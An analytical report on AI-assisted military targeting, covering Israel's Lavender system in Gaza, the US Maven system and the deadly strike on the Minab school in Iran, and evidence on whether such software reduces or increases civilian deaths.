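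Somebody had to set the score above which a person went on the list. The officers said that this threshold changed, and that when the army defined "Hamas operative" more loosely, the software began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. At its largest, early in the war, the list reportedly included about 37,000 people.

A third program, called Where's Daddy?, tracked people on the list and alerted officers when a target entered his family home, where the air force often bombed him. According to the officers, hours sometimes passed between the alert and the bombing. In some cases the target had left by then, and the strike killed only his family.

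### Twenty seconds and ten percent

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff reportedly checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found that about 90 percent had been marked correctly. The army then approved wide use of the list, and officers no longer had to examine the raw intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man, since Hamas has no women in its armed wing. At that speed, five people could review all 37,000 names in a 41-hour week.

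If one name in ten was wrong, the list included about 3,700 people with little or no connection to either group. Gaza had roughly 2.3 million inhabitants, so the software would have wrongly marked fewer than two in every thousand non-militants. Even that error rate, which would be impressive in most uses of machine learning, produces thousands of mistakes because, as in the worked example, people who are not targets vastly outnumber those who are. Not everyone on the list was bombed, and the reports do not establish how many of the mistaken names led to a strike.

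The 90 percent figure is also less reliable than it looks, because it came from one check and the share of correct names would fall whenever officers lowered the threshold. If the people who checked the sample used the same phone records as the software, they would have missed errors in those records, such as a phone still listed as a militant's after he had given it to a cousin.

The figure also did not cover the other people in the house. The officers told Abraham that the army accepted up to 15 or 20 expected civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and in some cases more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander. To estimate how many people were at home, software reportedly took the number who lived there before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents thought to have left. If that share was half, a house of ten people was counted as having five.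 But families tend to leave or stay together, so the real number was more likely to be ten or none, or more than ten if relatives had moved in.

Patrick Kingsley and colleagues at the New York Times separately support this part of the account in *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (2024), for which they reviewed military records and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. They found an order from 7 October 2023 that authorised officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. They also described a crude statistical model, based partly on phone use across a neighbourhood, that often replaced surveillance of the particular building.

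### Israel's denials

The Israeli military rejected Abraham's account in a statement that The Guardian published in April 2024. It denied that it uses AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces may attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the definitions in international law and in the military's own rules.

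The two accounts overlap more than the denial suggests. A database that cross-references sources can also produce scores, and an unofficial list can still determine whom officers look at. In a recorded talk at Tel Aviv University in 2023, a senior officer responsible for AI in Unit 8200, the Israeli signals intelligence agency, described a machine-learning tool that had helped find members of Hamas during the 2021 war. The officer also insisted that people make the decisions. The Guardian reported on the talk after the denial. The talk is evidence that the military had used software to predict who belonged to an armed group, but it does not show how the army used Lavender after October 2023.

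The statement and the officers' accounts of the analysts' checks could both be accurate, because the statement describes what the directives require and the officers described what they did. Analysts may not have had time for the independent examination that the directives call for.

The officers' accounts also call for caution. The officers were anonymous, they may have seen only part of the process, and the 20-second figure came from one person's description of his own work. The Guardian published the Lavender story at the same time as +972, but it drew on the same six people, so neither article independently confirms the other. The Israeli military could settle much of the dispute by releasing the time analysts spent on each name, which a computer system would normally log, but it has not done so.

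### Reporting from 2025

Later reports came from other journalists with other sources. In *As Israel uses US-made AI models in war, concerns arise about tech's role in who lives and who dies*, Michael Biesecker, Sam Mednick and Garance Burke of the Associated Press (2025) reported that the Israeli military used commercial AI to transcribe and translate intercepted material. An intelligence officer told them that the only incriminating evidence in several people's files was a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic, which listed about 1,000 school students due to sit exams. The officer noticed the mistake. He had also seen a machine translation that confused a word for part of a rocket launcher with the word for a payment, an error that the person checking it missed at first.

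These examples are minor, but they show people catching errors. The officer who caught them could read the original Arabic. A reviewer who saw only the Hebrew translation, or only a score that depended on it, would have had no way to notice them.

Sheera Frenkel and Natan Odenheimer (2025) reported in *Israel's A.I. Experiments in Gaza War Raise Ethical Concerns* that Israeli intelligence used an AI audio tool to work out roughly where a Hamas commander, Ibrahim Biari, was making his calls. An air strike on 31 October 2023 killed him and, according to the monitoring group Airwars, more than 125 civilians. In this case, people had chosen the target and the software helped to find him. Accepting an approximate location in a crowded area meant deciding how many other people to kill.

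Also in 2025, The Guardian and +972 reported that Unit 8200 kept a huge archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, and that staff had used it to research targets for bombing. Microsoft reviewed the matter and said it had found evidence for parts of the reporting. In September it cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft's statement supports the claim about storage, but the claim that the calls were used in targeting still rests on the news reports alone.

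### Where judgement failed in Gaza

If the officers' account is right, human judgement was missing mainly from target development. Vetting should establish whether the intelligence about a person is correct, and checking that the person is male does very little to establish that. Judgement was also missing during execution, when nobody confirmed that the man was still at home before the bomb fell. People did exercise a great deal of judgement in setting the civilian casualty limits, since commanders, not software, chose to accept up to 20 civilian deaths for a junior fighter.

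An army could have adopted the same casualty limits and bombed the same kinds of homes with a list compiled by hand, but the list would have been much shorter. The officers said that in earlier wars the army reserved this kind of targeting for senior commanders, partly because establishing someone's role and address took so much work. Software removed that constraint. Without algorithms, the army would probably have had the same tolerance for civilian deaths, but it probably would not have applied it to tens of thousands of low-ranking suspects. If analysts examined each case independently, as the military says, the failure lies much more with the casualty limits than with Lavender.

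### The pace of the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel began their joint attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The first day's total was more than twice the daily average for the rest of the month, which was a little over 400. A missile hit the school in Minab on that first day.

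American officials have been open about using AI in the campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's targeting platform, helped to identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March that advanced AI tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". His predecessor, Michael Kurilla, said at Vanderbilt University that the command had built a system that could handle more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours. Lyngaas recounts Kurilla saying that the difficulty of gathering and analysing data had limited the number of strikes in Afghanistan.

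The role of language models is less clear. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, identifying targets and simulating battles. President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude only hours earlier. The administration also told a federal court that the military had used Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company, to enable strikes on Iran (Akram-Boshar, 2026, *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit*). The government was defending one of Musk's data centres in that case, so it had a reason to stress how much the military needed the model. "Enable" could also cover anything from summarising reports to nominating targets.

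By July, Cooper had told Washington that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted", according to Axios sources cited by O'Connor. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. He also thought that the very short time for reviewing each target made mistakes certain. No one has published the share of the 13,000 targets that were wrong, and the error rate cannot be estimated from Minab, a single known error.

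### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall separating them appeared between 2013 and 2016 (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). By 2018 an image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Anyone who bought a recent commercial image could have seen these features.

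On the morning of 28 February, at least one American Tomahawk cruise missile hit the school during classes. President Trump suggested that Iran was to blame. Lowell, in *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, traces the suggestion to an early intelligence assessment that analysts dismissed almost immediately. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible, and The Washington Post (2026) confirmed this with an American official and a person familiar with the targeting.

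The administration has not directly accepted responsibility for the strike. The closest thing to an official admission came on 19 May, when Cooper said that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*).

The fullest account of the causes is a Bloomberg investigation published in September 2026, based on anonymous officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises it at length in a newsletter that is openly hostile to the administration. The headline overstates the finding, since the summary lists reliance on AI as one cause among several, along with old intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. A shorter summary by the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026) gives the same causes,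 apart from the staff cuts. None of these causes has been officially stated.

### An old record and a lost correction

The problem began years before the war, in the records that targeting staff use. US databases had listed the whole compound as a military site. According to Bloomberg's investigation, an analyst noticed as early as 2019 that part of it had changed, and recorded this in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. The correction never reached the people who later prepared the strike.

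In 2019 someone judged the evidence correctly, but the organisation then lost that judgement. The Defense Intelligence Agency runs both the old database and its long-delayed replacement. According to The Decoder, when Bloomberg asked about the flaws, a spokesperson pointed to the thorough work of the agency's analysts but did not address the flaws directly.

The same kind of failure happened without algorithms in May 1999, when an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, killing three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that planners had located the wrong building. The databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address, and an officer who doubted the target raised the matter but did not manage to stop the strike. In both attacks, 27 years apart, someone inside the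 system had seen a problem, but the information did not reach the right person in time.

Old records may also explain why the strike was so accurate. Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore reported in March, in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated information while planning strikes on the neighbouring base. Experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council later concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, ruling out a stray missile and damage from an attack on the base. The mistake was in the wider loop, and nothing seems to have malfunctioned in the narrow loop, since the missile went where people had sent it.

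### The people who might have objected

A no-strike list should protect a school even if its target folder is wrong. A former Pentagon employee told TribLive that staff had long known the list was out of date. He said the office responsible for it became much smaller under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and stopped updating it.

The office was part of a wider effort to reduce civilian harm, which the Pentagon set up in 2022 and ended in 2025. The effort was meant to deepen planning before attacks, including with up-to-date maps of where civilians were. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), current and former officials say it would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed. Some of them may have worked on the programme and have an interest in its reputation, but mapping civilians around a naval base could have revealed a school.

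Bloomberg's sources said civilian-harm staff had been cut by about 90 percent, leaving fewer than 20 people across the department. Central Command's team reportedly went from ten people to one, a figure also given in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026). Captain Tim Hawkins, the command's spokesman, denied that it had only one person on the task but would not give another number. According to Bloomberg's sources, no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

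Judgement was absent at this step because the people whose job was to object did not see the target. Leaders chose to cut those staff, and could have done so without using AI. Confidence in software may have made the cuts easier to accept, but none of the officials quoted has said so.

### Maven and the missing minutes

Software mattered most at the next step, when staff had to turn old records into a target list for the first day of the assault. The order for a large assault came in the last days of February. According to Bloomberg's sources, Maven helped cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about a site, but it did not flag Minab.

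The staff seem to have believed that software was checking for stale records when it wasn't. A person who thinks the software has already checked has a reason not to look, and the absence of a warning then seems reassuring. This kind of automation bias is less studied than trusting a machine's answer.

Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. The first claim reasonably describes a supplier's role, but if neither the company nor the staff thought that finding bad intelligence was their job, nobody was doing it. After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies and anything that would disqualify a target. Central Command has also tightened its procedures, according to The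 Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). "Recommended" could mean that Maven proposed a site no one had considered, or that it pulled an existing entry from the database and moved it up the list. The second is more likely, since the compound had been recorded as a military site for years. In that case, the software repeated an old human error and made it look current.

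### Warnings and the final approval

Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee in the spring of 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions", and said that AI was not making lethal decisions. He was speaking about the Pentagon's practice in general. David Petraeus, a retired general who once ran Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab, but he was giving his opinion as an outsider. Neither man identified the person who approved the strike or described what that person saw.

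Anonymous sources have gone further. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed people rather than AI for the strike. In July, CNN reported that senior commanders had approved strikes in Iran, including the one on the school, despite warnings that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. Two of its sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. According to Common Dreams, three sources told CNN about the warnings.

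If that is right, the final approval was a real decision and a bad one. The commanders would have had a reason for doubt and chosen to act quickly anyway, without being deceived by anything on a screen. The lack of a warning from Maven, which staff had reportedly expected, would also matter less, because the warning was already in the databases.

How much weight commanders should have given the warning depends largely on what it contained. A message that this building might be a school should stop a strike at once. A mark showing that nobody had reviewed a record for several years is much weaker, especially if hundreds of other records carried the same mark. With 1,000 targets due in a day, commanders could have acted on such a mark only by delaying many strikes or ordering quick checks with new images. CNN's account suggests the weaker kind of warning, since it refers to potential targets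 in general. But for a fixed site like a naval base, a new image was the obvious remedy, and a day's delay would have mattered much less than for a moving truck.

Formal responsibility is clear. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that the people who use an AI tool, and their commanders, are responsible for using it lawfully. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs, said investigators would ask whether it had been reasonable to rely on the intelligence and the output of any AI system involved. Lyngaas points out that commanders or their advisers have to know where their intelligence comes from, whether or not AI has curated it. At Minab, that would have meant asking when someone had last looked at the building.

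### How many people died

The counts differ, partly because officials published some within days and partly because news outlets interpreted the same Iranian figure differently.

The UN experts form the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which the Human Rights Council set up in 2022. Their report, dated 14 September 2026, covers Minab and a second strike on the same day in Lamerd, where they counted 22 dead. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* gives a total of at least 178 civilians for the two, which leaves 156 for Minab. Other accounts of the report give 157. Early figures also appear in Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel (2026), in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, and in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*

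| Who gave the figure | Dead | Children among them | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 | Shalev |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 | Shalev |
| Iranian state media | 168 | Most | AP |
| Iranian state media | At least 182 | At least 168 | Cohen and colleagues |
| NPR, in March | At least 165 | Not given | Bowman and colleagues |
| Iran's ambassador to the UN | At least 175 | Most | Newswav |

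AP treats the state media's figure of 168 as the total death toll, while Cohen and colleagues treat it as the number of children killed and add 14 teachers. The counts of 156 and 157 are probably the best, because the prosecutor broke his down by type of victim, including 26 teachers and seven parents, and the UN investigators arrived at almost the same total. AP notes that there has been no final accounting.

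### The inquiries

The UN mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. This standard of proof is lower than a criminal court would require, and the report is not legally binding. The investigators wrote to Washington three times and received no reply. The White House dismissed the Human Rights Council's work as "unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. In AP's account, neither response addressed whether the school was the intended point of impact.

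The Pentagon's own inquiry could answer most of the open questions, since it has access to the target folder, the databases and the records of who approved what. On 26 November 2026, nearly nine months after the strike, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had not released its findings. Officials had told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. A spokesperson said only that the matter remained under investigation.

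This silence affects targeting as well as accountability, because the assessment step depends on such findings. Some Pentagon personnel reportedly knew within hours that the United States was responsible. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk lies in whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", more than in whether a human or a machine decides.

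### Would it have happened without AI?

The old record, the lost correction and the staff cuts would all have existed without Maven. A Revolutionary Guard naval base would have been an obvious target on the first day of any war with Iran, so the compound might well have been on a much shorter list compiled by hand. Based on the reported facts, the strike could easily have happened with 1990s technology, as the Belgrade bombing did.

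Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) makes the best case that AI still mattered. It accepts that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence, but argues that AI carried it into decisions faster and on a larger scale, with fewer chances to verify it. Lewis makes a similar point from experience. The civilian deaths he studied often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and he thinks an AI system that copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors.

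The argument is strongest on the vetting step. If people had needed hours for each target, some of them might have opened a recent image. But people who have time to check do not always do so. Commanders willing to ignore warnings for the sake of speed might have hurried a human staff just as much. They could also have used a far larger staff, like the targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. AI probably increased the number of targets a small staff could send forward in a day, and therefore the number of old records that could lead to strikes before anyone looked at them again.

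According to the Israeli officers, Lavender produced nominations in Gaza that would not otherwise have existed, so some of its errors were new. At Minab, people had made the error earlier, and the software reportedly passed it along. More accurate software might have nominated fewer innocent people in Gaza, but it would not have helped at Minab unless someone had also given it a current image of the school or connected it to the system where the analyst had left the correction in 2019.

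## Does algorithmic targeting spare civilians?

A program that compared the target folder for the Minab school with a recent satellite image could have warned staff that something was wrong. The humanitarian case for decision support rests on this kind of help. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) summarise, and question, the claim that faster processing and better pattern recognition should mean fewer human errors and fewer dead civilians. Supporters can accept that software makes mistakes, because the people it helps make them too.

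Commanders foresee some civilian deaths and accept them after weighing them against the military gain. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (international humanitarian law, the law of war) points out that others happen because analysts misidentified the target or never noticed the civilians near it. An analyst who has watched drone video for most of a day can miss a child walking into the frame, and one who expects to see fighters may mistake farm tools for rifles. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians by mistake. The US Air Force's inspector general blamed this partly on a lack of high-resolution video, as Marguiles (2025) notes in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*.

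Software does not tire, and can search more sources than a staff has time to open. It could pick out every target folder that nobody has updated in three years, or check each proposed target against a list of schools and clinics. If it handled the routine cases well, people would have more time for the hard ones.

### Twelve ways that civilians come to harm

Larry Lewis did much of the research behind the case for using AI to reduce civilian harm, though he thinks the greatest risk is that nobody checks the answer after a strike. According to Just Security's page on him, he studied American operations in Iraq, Afghanistan and elsewhere, and wrote a 2012 report for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on the lessons of a decade of war. In 2022 he and Andrew Ilachinski wrote *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* for CNA, an American research organisation that began as an adviser to the navy.

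Lewis and Ilachinski began with how civilian harm happens, because they thought nobody had yet described it in detail. CNA reports that an analysis of more than 2,000 real incidents found 12 pathways to harm, and that AI could at least partly reduce the harm from each. For example, it could give planners more information about civilians' patterns of life, such as when a market is busy. Many of the techniques already exist and have been useful for other problems. CNA also warns in its summary of the report that no solution will eliminate the risk.

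This is a better starting point than a general promise of accuracy, because it is based on what would have helped in strikes that went wrong. But it is a judgement about what tools could do. It is also easier to design a warning for a past mistake, when everyone knows which fact mattered, than to design one that doesn't raise false alarms on the hundreds of days when nothing is wrong.

A tool could help spare civilians even if it were less accurate than the analysts using it. Livingstone cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30 percent. Suppose the overall figures were the chances of noticing a civilian near a target, and that analysts and software missed people independently. The analyst alone would miss 16 civilians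 in every 100, and the two together would miss about six. The real gain could still save lives, but it would be smaller because some people, such as someone standing under a tree, are hard for both to see.

### What militaries ask for

A military can use the same detector to find trucks to attack or families to avoid, and somebody has to decide which. Feldstein, the former State Department official, told O'Connor that militaries mainly use targeting systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. The Pentagon's AI budget for 2026 is more than $13 billion, but Just Security, an American website on law and national security, found that nobody there appears to be responsible for directing AI investment towards civilian protection, or even for working out what that would involve.

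American commanders talk mostly about AI's speed. According to DefenseScoop, Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI can turn processes that took hours or even days "into seconds" and that humans always make the final decisions. He also promised "smarter" decisions, but that does not necessarily mean fewer civilian deaths. The Israeli military wants its Gospel system to match human identifications completely, which would make the software at best as good as an analyst.

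Companies make stronger claims. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said the United States can now target "more precisely, more accurately, more quickly", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir CEO* (2026). By November, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) was describing a new focus on civilian protection and linking it to the company's prospects in a divided Washington.

"Precise" often describes a weapon that lands where someone aimed it, even if they aimed at the wrong building. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026) argues that phrases such as "precision targeting" and "surgical strikes" influence how people understand violence and make it seem normal. Karp may well be right that American weapons hit their aim points more reliably, but how many of the target nominations are correct matters more for civilians, and he gave no figure for that.

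### The car at Barisha

During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, software detected a vehicle that people had missed near the compound, and the ground commander then had it attacked. Shabibi reports that the survivor, Barakat, a 35-year-old father of five, had spent the day working at an olive press with two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. They were driving him home through the Syrian village of Barisha, about 300 metres from the compound, and had stopped to buy coffee.

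Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that helicopters arrived and suddenly hit him and his two friends. The attack killed both friends, and Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

After the US military rejected Barakat's claim and NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book. Barakat and NPR's reporting are therefore the main sources for who was in the car, and Manson's reporting is the source for the detection.

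If both are right, the detector worked, but the three men would probably have reached home without it. Better detection gives people more to judge, and if they judge badly or in a hurry, more innocent people can die. On another night, the same software might have warned a helicopter crew that a family's car was coming down the road. A single case cannot show whether detection more often harms civilians or protects them.

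### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi also tried a larger comparison, which Airwars and The Intercept published in November 2026. Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007. According to Manson, Maven's detectors arrived at Baledogle airbase there in December 2017. Shabibi compared the two years before that month with the two years after. The first three rows below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the analysis, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the last row follows from them.

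| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19 or so.

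The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly nine out of 64 to just over 30 out of 153. With numbers this small, the difference could be due to chance. If the true risk had been the same in both periods, a gap at least this large would still appear roughly one time in four.

The rules for strikes also changed in March 2017, when President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". The Intercept (2020) reported that this removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not kill or injure civilians. Before that, US forces could usually attack suspected members of the armed group al-Shabaab only if they posed a threat to the United States. Afterwards, according to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, the military could kill anyone it judged to be a member. The administration also let officers lower in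 the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Any of these changes could have increased the number of strikes and the harm from each one, even if software played no part.

Outsiders also cannot tell which of the 153 strikes used Maven, because that is classified. Maven may have contributed to most of them or to very few. The Intercept acknowledges that other factors played a part, and that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

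The looser rules came in about nine months before Maven, so the "before" period mixes strikes under the old rules with strikes under the new ones. Comparing only the strikes between March and December 2017 with the later ones would be fairer because it would hold the main rule change roughly constant, but it would leave even fewer strikes to work with.

The software was also primitive. Manson reports that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 percent. They may have done better in Somalia, since developers first trained them on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, called Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. Manson writes that mistakes there carried less operational risk, but this did not make them less dangerous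 for Somalis.

Shabibi is right that no evidence from Somalia shows AI reducing harm. The headline of The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is accurate about the dates, but readers could easily take it to mean that AI caused the rise, which the figures cannot show. Because the figures concern early detectors, they also cannot show whether a program built to find old records or nearby schools would save anyone.

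### What Central Command changed

The Pentagon has since begun to build some of what Lewis and Ilachinski had in mind. The Yeshiva World, citing Bloomberg, reported in September 2026 that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System after the Minab strike. The software now rechecks the intelligence behind a target and helps analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use.

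Central Command has added more open-source intelligence, or publicly available information, to show what civilians are doing around a target. It has also strengthened its procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. Of these changes, the added intelligence could matter most because it gives reviewers evidence that was not in the original target folder. Albergotti reports that at Minab, people with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite images with old ones.

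The software cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If it flags an old record and an analyst drops the target, the record may stay in the database, where another staff could use it. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that wrong intelligence will lead to deadly errors. The Pentagon has not published a test of the new checks, so outsiders do not know how many bad records the checks catch or how often they raise false alarms.

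A checking tool can also make people check less. Suppose 20 folders in a batch are out of date and analysts working alone would notice 10 of them. If a tool catches 16, four get through instead of 10, even if the analysts stop checking. If the tool catches only eight and the analysts stop checking, 12 get through. If they keep checking and can spot half of what the tool misses, six get through. The new features could therefore protect civilians or put them at greater risk, depending on how many outdated folders they catch, which Central Command has not disclosed, and on how its staff respond.

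These features arrived within seven months of the strike, which suggests that they were not very hard to build. Central Command could probably have had them before the war if somebody had required them.

### Fewer mistakes per strike, but more strikes

Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez, a lawyer on the UN secretary-general's advisory body on AI, opposes relying on AI systems to find targets. In *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024), she warns that training data may cause them to misidentify targets. If enemy fighters once used a school bus or an ambulance, for example, a system might treat every school bus or ambulance as a lawful target. She also thinks advertised success rates could mislead buyers, because some systems keep learning, so their error rates keep changing.

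These are possibilities rather than battlefield findings, and good testing might catch some of them. Her argument about scale is harder to answer. Even a system with a low error rate could put thousands of civilians at risk if it produces targets fast enough.

Suppose a military staff strikes 100 targets chosen by hand, and 10 of them are wrong. With software it strikes 400, and 5 percent, or 20, are wrong. The number of mistaken strikes doubles even though the error rate halves. A company could then advertise a lower error rate while a monitoring group reported more mistaken strikes, and both would be telling the truth.

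The Israeli officers' accounts of Gaza and Kurilla's remarks about Afghanistan both suggest that the work of preparing targets used to limit the number of strikes. If so, software increases the number of strikes as well as their accuracy. If staff had struck 400 targets by hand, 40 would have been wrong, but that is a good defence of the software only if the military would have carried out those strikes anyway.

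More strikes could still save civilians if they ended a war sooner. The Iran campaign has so far provided little evidence for this. In late November, nearly nine months into the war, O'Connor reported that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. One war is not enough to settle the question, but anyone making this argument has to show that the additional targets were worth striking, not just that there were more of them.

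### What a fair comparison would need

To find out whether software spares civilians, researchers would need records of which strikes used it. They would then need to compare strikes with and without it that had similar targets, places and weapons, the same rules of engagement and the same level of approval. Otherwise the results could be misleading, because staff may use the software most often for urgent strikes in crowded cities, which are dangerous for civilians with or without it. Introducing a system at one headquarters a few months before another would allow such a comparison without a long delay at the second.

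Researchers would also have to count rejected target nominations. If a commander spares a building because of a warning from the software, the people inside never appear in casualty data, so a study of strikes alone would leave out the cases where the software helped most. They would also need the total number of strikes, because harm per strike does not show whether the software led to additional ones.

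A reliable comparison would require data on hundreds of strikes. Suppose civilians are harmed in 20 percent of strikes without the system. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 10 percent, researchers would need about 200 strikes with the system and 200 without it. To detect a fall to 15 percent, they would need about 900 of each. The Somalia data cover 64 strikes in one group and 153 in the other, too few to reliably detect even a halving of the risk. The Iran campaign had more than enough strikes, but if nearly all of them went through Maven, too few were made without it to allow a comparison.

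Someone other than the military would also have to count the dead. US Africa Command at one point acknowledged two civilian deaths in Somalia, a woman and a child. Airwars thought the true number might be as much as 6,800 percent higher, according to Somaliland Current's *New data shows the U.S. military is severely undercounting civilian casualties*. The Nation reported that Amnesty International found credible evidence of 14 civilian deaths in only five strikes, while the command was claiming none.

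Outside counts also have weaknesses. Airwars compiles its Somali records from local and foreign news, military statements, human rights groups and social media. *Back Again How Airborne Strikes Against al Shabaab Further U.S. Imperialism* (2023) extracted 329 likely American strikes against al-Shabaab and al-Qaeda from those records. The US command had claimed 245 of them. Attributing the other 84, about a quarter, to American aircraft depends on someone else's judgement.

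That judgement is difficult, partly because sources disagree about how many strikes US forces carried out. According to Horn Diplomat, a UN analysis described 74 air strikes in Somalia between January 2016 and October 2017 and classed only 14 as "US supported". Airwars attributes 64 strikes to US forces over a slightly longer period. The two may have used different definitions, but a gap this large could change the result of any comparison. Reporters may also have paid more attention to Somalia as the strikes became more frequent, in which case recorded harm would rise faster than actual harm.

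Even so, outside counts can prove accurate. In August 2026 it became public that the United States had acknowledged killing more than 140 civilians in two attacks in Yemen in 2025. *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports that the admission came in a review that Congress requires, after Airwars had documented the strikes one by one. A fair study could start with cases that both sides accept, then have independent investigators examine the disputed ones without telling them which strikes had used the software.

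The Pentagon is now less able to take part in such a study. According to Zhang, in 2025 it cut its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from 40 people to nine and stopped developing a database that would have helped track harm from American operations. When Airwars tried to submit evidence of civilian casualties to Southern Command, which runs the American strikes on boats in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific, the command replied that it lacked the infrastructure to handle such reports.

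## What do law and policy require before a weapon is released?

International humanitarian law requires armies to check what they attack, whether a person or a program proposed the target. Most of its duties fall on the people who plan an attack, long before a pilot or missile crew is involved. The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but the American and Israeli governments accept its core rules on choosing targets as customary law, which binds states regardless of which treaties they have joined.

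### Duties on the people who plan

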